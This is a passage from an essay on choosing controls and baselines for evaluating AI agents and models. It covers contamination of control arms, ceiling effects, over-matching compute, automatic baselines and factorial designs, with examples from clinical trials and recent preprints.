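| GPT-5 without the scaffold | 0.960 | −0.057 |

The scaffold clearly helps Opus. With it, Opus's lead over the students, who represent usual practice, was not significant. Someone who could switch to GPT-5 would do better without the scaffold, although a fair comparison with the strongest alternative would also have to include the two models' costs.

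The null suits an explanatory trial, which measures the effect of receiving a treatment, and usual practice suits a pragmatic one, which measures the effect of offering it. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages where these effects differed widely. The delivery system missed 20% of the children meant to receive the vitamin. Offering it cut deaths by about 40%, but the estimated cut was more than 70% among children the system could reach. The gap is so wide because the missed children were at higher risk. These rounded figures imply that their death rate was about three times that of reachable children who did not receive vitamin A.

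The investigators cared more about the 70%, because the real programme would add the vitamin to a common food instead. A developer whose agent often ignores its memory module has the same choice. The average over all runs predicts what customers will get from the current version, and the effect in runs that use the module suggests what a better version could achieve. Dodd and colleagues advise researchers to decide before the trial which of these they want.

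### The case for always using the strongest baseline

Many of the gains in earlier sections shrank or vanished against a better control, so it is tempting to skip the weaker ones altogether. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A comparison exists to help someone decide whether to use the treatment.
2. Someone who rejects the treatment will put the same effort into the best alternative.
3. The treatment is therefore worth only its lead over that alternative.
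4. A treatment that beats the strongest alternative also beats every weaker one, so weaker controls add nothing.

The strongest alternative seems to be the right baseline for a claim that a method is the best available. Beating only a badly tuned AdamW, for example, does not show that a new optimizer is the best available.

People often run ablations to find out how a system works, with no decision to make. When they do have a decision to make, those who reject a treatment don't always turn to the best alternative, which may need weeks of tuning or an expert they can't hire. In that case they will carry on as before, so usual practice is the right control for them.

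A less obvious gap in the fourth step is that it covers only treatments that win. A tie with the strongest baseline doesn't show that the treatment does nothing. The control may already contain the treatment, it may score too high for anything to improve on it, or the researchers may have equalised the factor through which the treatment works.

### Controls that already contain the treatment

Contamination is a common concern in trials of talking therapies, where one therapist may treat patients in both arms and patients may discuss their treatment with each other. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covered 234 mental-health trials that discussed the problem. Only 23 of them had counted how many control participants received the treatment. Among those 23, the median share was 13%, and the middle half of the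 trials ranged from 5% to 33%.

Herbert and colleagues' simple correction divides the measured effect by the difference between the arms in the share of people treated. If everyone in the treatment arm and 13% of the control arm received a therapy, a measured effect of 6 points becomes 6/0.87, or 6.9 points. If 33% of the control arm received it, the effect becomes 9 points. The correction assumes that assignment itself doesn't affect people who would have had the same treatment in either arm.

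At 13%, contamination is a modest problem. Many researchers try to prevent it by randomising whole clinics or schools instead of individuals, but Magill and colleagues found little sign that this changes the results. In four trials that used both methods, randomising individuals gave the smaller effect for only eight of 21 outcomes. Randomising clinics also introduces other biases, so the comparison can't show that contamination is harmless.

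Many software projects include an AGENTS.md file that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to run its tests. In the preprint *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. On average, files written by a language model lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4. Neither change was significant. The model-written files also made each task 23% more expensive.

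The agents without the file could still read the project's other documentation, which often holds the same facts. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore deleted that documentation (the text files, the example code and the documentation folder) and ran the test again. In the repeated test, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points.

About half of this apparent swing of almost 5 points comes from a change in the agents. To save money, the second test left out Claude Code, which had lost 8 points with these files in the first test. The other three agents had gained 0.2 points on average. For them, removing the documentation increased the benefit by about 2.5 points, which is small enough to be chance when each agent tries each task once. The result is consistent with the contamination explanation but doesn't establish it.

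The preprint *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) reports a larger contrast in its tests of written descriptions of source files. Agents that had to repair a file without seeing it passed 8% of the tests on average, and a good description raised this to 71%. When agents could read the code, the description gave no benefit. They solved 33 of 58 tasks without it and 29 with it (p = 0.22).

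The two experiments differ in more than access to the code. They used different tasks, models and descriptions, and the agent that couldn't see the file had to write all of it from scratch. Arman and Molybog also claim to have confirmed that their method can detect a real improvement, but their evidence doesn't confirm this, since 15 of 29 tasks were solved with an established form of help and 14 with no help.

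Their small experiments show more clearly when a description helps. In one, a program checked access rules in the order they were listed, but its owner wanted deny rules to override allow rules, which nothing in the code revealed. On three programs with hidden requirements of this kind, a small model failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. When the description only restated readable code, it made no difference.

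In experiments like these, every control run may have access to the treatment's information. Herbert and colleagues' correction then fails, because the share of runs treated is nearly the same in both groups. Researchers have to remove the other source of the information, as Gloaguen and colleagues did, which changes the question the experiment answers. Developers with well-documented projects should go by the test that keeps the documentation, and those with no documentation should go by the test that removes it.

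Contamination is a particular concern when a study claims that two methods are equally good. Dodd and colleagues point out that switching between treatments makes the arms of a trial more alike, which makes it too easy to conclude that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Similarly, researchers can wrongly conclude that documentation is useless if every arm of their test has access to it.

### Too little room to improve

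Zhu and colleagues' scaffold helped weaker models far more than the strongest ones. The last column below divides each gain by the distance between the model's score without the scaffold and the maximum of 1:

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.017 | 22% |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 0.108 | 74% |
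| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 0.103 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 0.106 | 43% |

Zhu and colleagues found no detectable gain for GPT-5 and suggest that scaffolding brings diminishing returns once a model negotiates better than people do. But GPT-5 could not have gained more than 0.040 in this exercise. Gemini's gain was more than ten times GPT-5's in raw points, but less than twice GPT-5's when each is measured as a share of the possible gain. The strongest models still gained the smallest share, so diminishing returns may be part of the explanation. With only 20 negotiations per arm, though, 25% is a very rough estimate. A harder negotiation would test for diminishing returns better than any rescaling of these results.

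Tasks that an agent never solves also hide effects, and these tasks differ between agents. In the preprint *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex real programming tasks from three projects, three times each, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with it. Codex's was 58.8% without and 56.9% with.

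On most tasks, an agent either passed every time or failed every time, so the file had little chance to change the result. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six had mixed results for only one agent. If researchers pick tasks that are of medium difficulty for one agent, those tasks may therefore be unable to show any effect with another. Khatri chose some of the tasks by trying them on Codex first.

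The study was also small, with 17 tasks and three runs of each. Khatri estimated by simulation that a study of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting an effect of 10 points would require 120 to 200 tasks.

A pass rate can also miss benefits such as shorter working time. One project's file included a warning that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and its working time was 23% lower. This result is tentative because it comes from five tasks and an analysis Khatri added afterwards, but it is a reason to record time and cost even when the claim is about success.

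### Matching away the effect

Suppose a prompt tells a model to check every step of its reasoning. The model then writes 2,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. A careful researcher might worry that the two arms used different amounts of computation and equalise them. There are two ways to do this, and with these invented results they disagree badly:

| Length of reasoning | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Effect |
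|---|---|---|---|
| Each model stops when it is ready | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Software makes the control continue to 2,000 tokens | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Software stops both models at 1,000 tokens | 60% | 46% | −14 |

If the prompt works by making the model reason for longer, the second row removes nearly all of its effect, an error called over-matching. The same error would occur in a sleeping pill trial that compared only patients who slept the same number of hours.

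The +1 is still correct, but it only measures whether checking is a better use of 2,000 tokens than other reasoning. It doesn't show that the prompt does nothing. The −14 matters to someone with a strict length limit, but it mostly reflects answers that the limit cut off.

Making the control continue is also an intervention, because the software has to block the end of the answer and perhaps add a word such as "wait". That word may prompt the model to check its work, in which case the control receives some of the treatment. Raising the limit alone doesn't ensure equal usage, because a model may leave most of the extra room unused, as Tran and Kiela's single agent did.

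Whether to match a resource between the treatment and the control depends on the claim. Equal tokens suit a test of debate between agents, because the claim is that exchanging views helps. The claim for the checking prompt is that one sentence gets a model to think harder, so its main control should be free to stop early, and the paper should report the doubled length next to the gain. A developer deciding whether the extra 1,000 tokens are worth buying also needs a control with the same number of tokens.

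### Baselines built by a language model

Researchers often leave out the strongest alternative because building it takes time and they have little reason to want it to succeed. The preprint *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build alternatives for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each proposed a new deep learning method. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs without their answers and a description of the task, and wrote one program. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, without internet access or any pretrained model. A separate program then scored the predictions.

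To compare tasks with different measures, the paper also scores a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average of the training data. Write Z for its score, D for the published deep learning score and S for the new baseline's score. The strength of the baseline is:

(S − Z) / (D − Z)

A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method. Over five attempts per task, the median strength was 0.955 and the mean 0.857. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical attempt equalled or beat the published method.

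"Simple" here means that the baseline takes little effort to build. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and 157 programs produced a score. Of these, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used a neural network library. Another 23 attempts produced no score. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and does not change the median.

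The percentages depend on the trivial predictor, which serves as the null. Suppose the published method scores 0.90 and the baseline 0.88. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the baseline's strength is 95%. If it scores 0.80, the strength is 80%, although the gap between the two methods is the same. Even a baseline with 95% strength can be worse by enough to matter in practice, since in this example it makes 20% more errors than the published method.

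Ellington and colleagues then took away information step by step, on nine tasks:

| What the model received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| The paper's text and all the training data | 0.88 |
| All the training data, without the paper's text | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Half of the training data | 0.80 |
| A tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| No training data | 0.17 |
| No training data and no test inputs | 0.00 |

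Only the results without training data differ significantly from the first row. The model seems to need the data far more than it needs the paper, so a reviewer could have it build a baseline without showing it how the new method works. Because performance collapses without the data, Opus is also unlikely to have remembered the answers from its own training, though it may have remembered which methods suit this kind of data.

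The comparison with published scores has weaknesses. The task notes often stated the score to beat, and Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the published methods under the same conditions. They could also use only studies that had released their data, and those studies may not be typical.

A match between the automatic baseline and a published method is stronger evidence than a shortfall, much as in *PACE*'s rule for controls that use fewer resources. If the baseline matches the method after half an hour on an ordinary processor, the method's complexity is not necessary for that accuracy. A better baseline may still exist when the automatic one falls short. Six tasks had a strength below 0.5, all with raw inputs such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, and at least one attempt failed altogether on each. More computation might also help. On nine tasks, mean strength was 0.88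 after one attempt and 0.96 after five hours of repeated attempts, though this difference was not significant and the longer runs had access to the published scores.

An automatic baseline can't replace a comparison with usual practice, because scientists in a field may rely on an older specialised model that performs worse than the automatic baseline or much better.

### The price of testing every combination

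A factorial design tests every combination of components, so researchers don't have to choose which others to keep in place when they remove one. The number of versions doubles with each added component. Five components give 2⁵ = 32 versions, or 160 runs with five seeds each. If each run covers 100 tasks, the agent has to make 16,000 attempts. If the components are parts of a training recipe, the team has to train 160 models.

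Each of the 160 runs in the full factorial design helps to estimate the effect of every component, because half the versions contain a given component and half don't. Each average effect therefore compares 80 runs with the other 80. A leave-one-out ablation with five seeds per version takes only 30 runs, but it compares five runs with five for each effect, so the standard error is four times as large. It would need 480 runs to match the factorial design's precision.

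The factorial design is therefore an efficient way to estimate the average effects of all five components. But these averages include many versions that nobody would use, such as an agent with a reflection step and no tools. Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects, because the estimate of how much one component changes the effect of another has twice the standard error.

With five components, the team could halve the number of runs by testing only the 16 versions that have one, three or five of them. This still gives each component's average effect if four-way interactions are negligible. But researchers can't distinguish an interaction between two components from an interaction among the other three, so they have to assume that three-way interactions are small.

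Two arms are enough when the team has a question about one component and the rest of the system will stay as it is. If another component probably does a similar job, as with the notes file and the memory module, two more arms complete a 2×2 design for that pair. The full factorial is worth running when the team is still deciding which of several components to keep and has little idea which ones overlap.

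### Arms for a study of a memory module

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that can keep notes in a file. It has built a memory module that raises the number of tokens per task by 30%, and it wants to know whether to include it. All versions of the agent can run a project's visible tests, and the company scores them with hidden tests on a copy of the finished work. Six arms would cover its questions:

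| Arm | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Module and notes file | 63% |
| Notes file only | 55% |
| Module only | 60% |
| Neither | 40% |
| Notes file, with the module's tokens spent on retrying tasks that fail the visible tests | 62% |
| Notes file, and a module that returns notes from unrelated projects | 54% |

The first four scores come from the earlier 2×2 example. The company's customers already have the notes file, so the 55% arm represents usual practice, and the module adds 8 points for them. Comparing the two arms without a file shows the module's effect when the control isn't contaminated by one.

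The retrying agent is the strongest alternative. The module scores only one point higher, so the company can't claim that memory is the best use of the extra tokens. But retrying depends on visible tests, so a customer whose project has none may still prefer the module. The arm with unrelated notes scores 9 points below the real module and about the same as the file alone, which suggests that the gain comes from the content of the notes.

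For any of these comparisons, if two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, the company needs about 620 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in success rate. To avoid floor and ceiling effects, it could first run the file-only agent on the tasks and set aside those it always or never solves. It should then do new runs for the study and also report results for the full set, because customers will bring easy and impossible tasks too.

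If six arms are too expensive, which ones to drop depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A company that will never sell the agent without a notes file can drop the two arms that lack one. It should keep the retrying agent, because only that arm could show that the module works but isn't worth buying.

Readers need the same information about every arm, and they need it most for the controls, which papers tend to describe in a line. For the agent with only a notes file, the record might look like this:

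| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, limit on output length |
| Prompt | The full text the model received, without the two sentences about the module |
| Tools | Command line, file editor and notes file; the agent wrote notes in 71% of runs |
| Access to the treatment's information | The agent reread its own earlier fixes in 35% of runs |
| Development | Six versions of the prompt on 50 practice tasks, the same as for the module |
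| Resources per task | 31 model calls, 420,000 input tokens, 18,000 output tokens, $0.90, 11 minutes |
| Feedback during the run | Visible tests only |
| Tasks and repeats | 620 tasks, three seeds, with the rule for choosing the tasks |
| Failed runs | Nine crashes in 1,860 runs; the company repeated each once and scored a second crash as a failure |
| Result | The arm's own score with its uncertainty, as well as its difference from the full agent |

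The entry on access to the treatment's information is the easiest to forget, because completing it requires reading the logs of an arm that was expected to contain nothing of interest. Publishing the outcome of every attempt would also help, because another team could then select the tasks that resemble its own, or compare different pairs of the company's arms, without repeating the runs.
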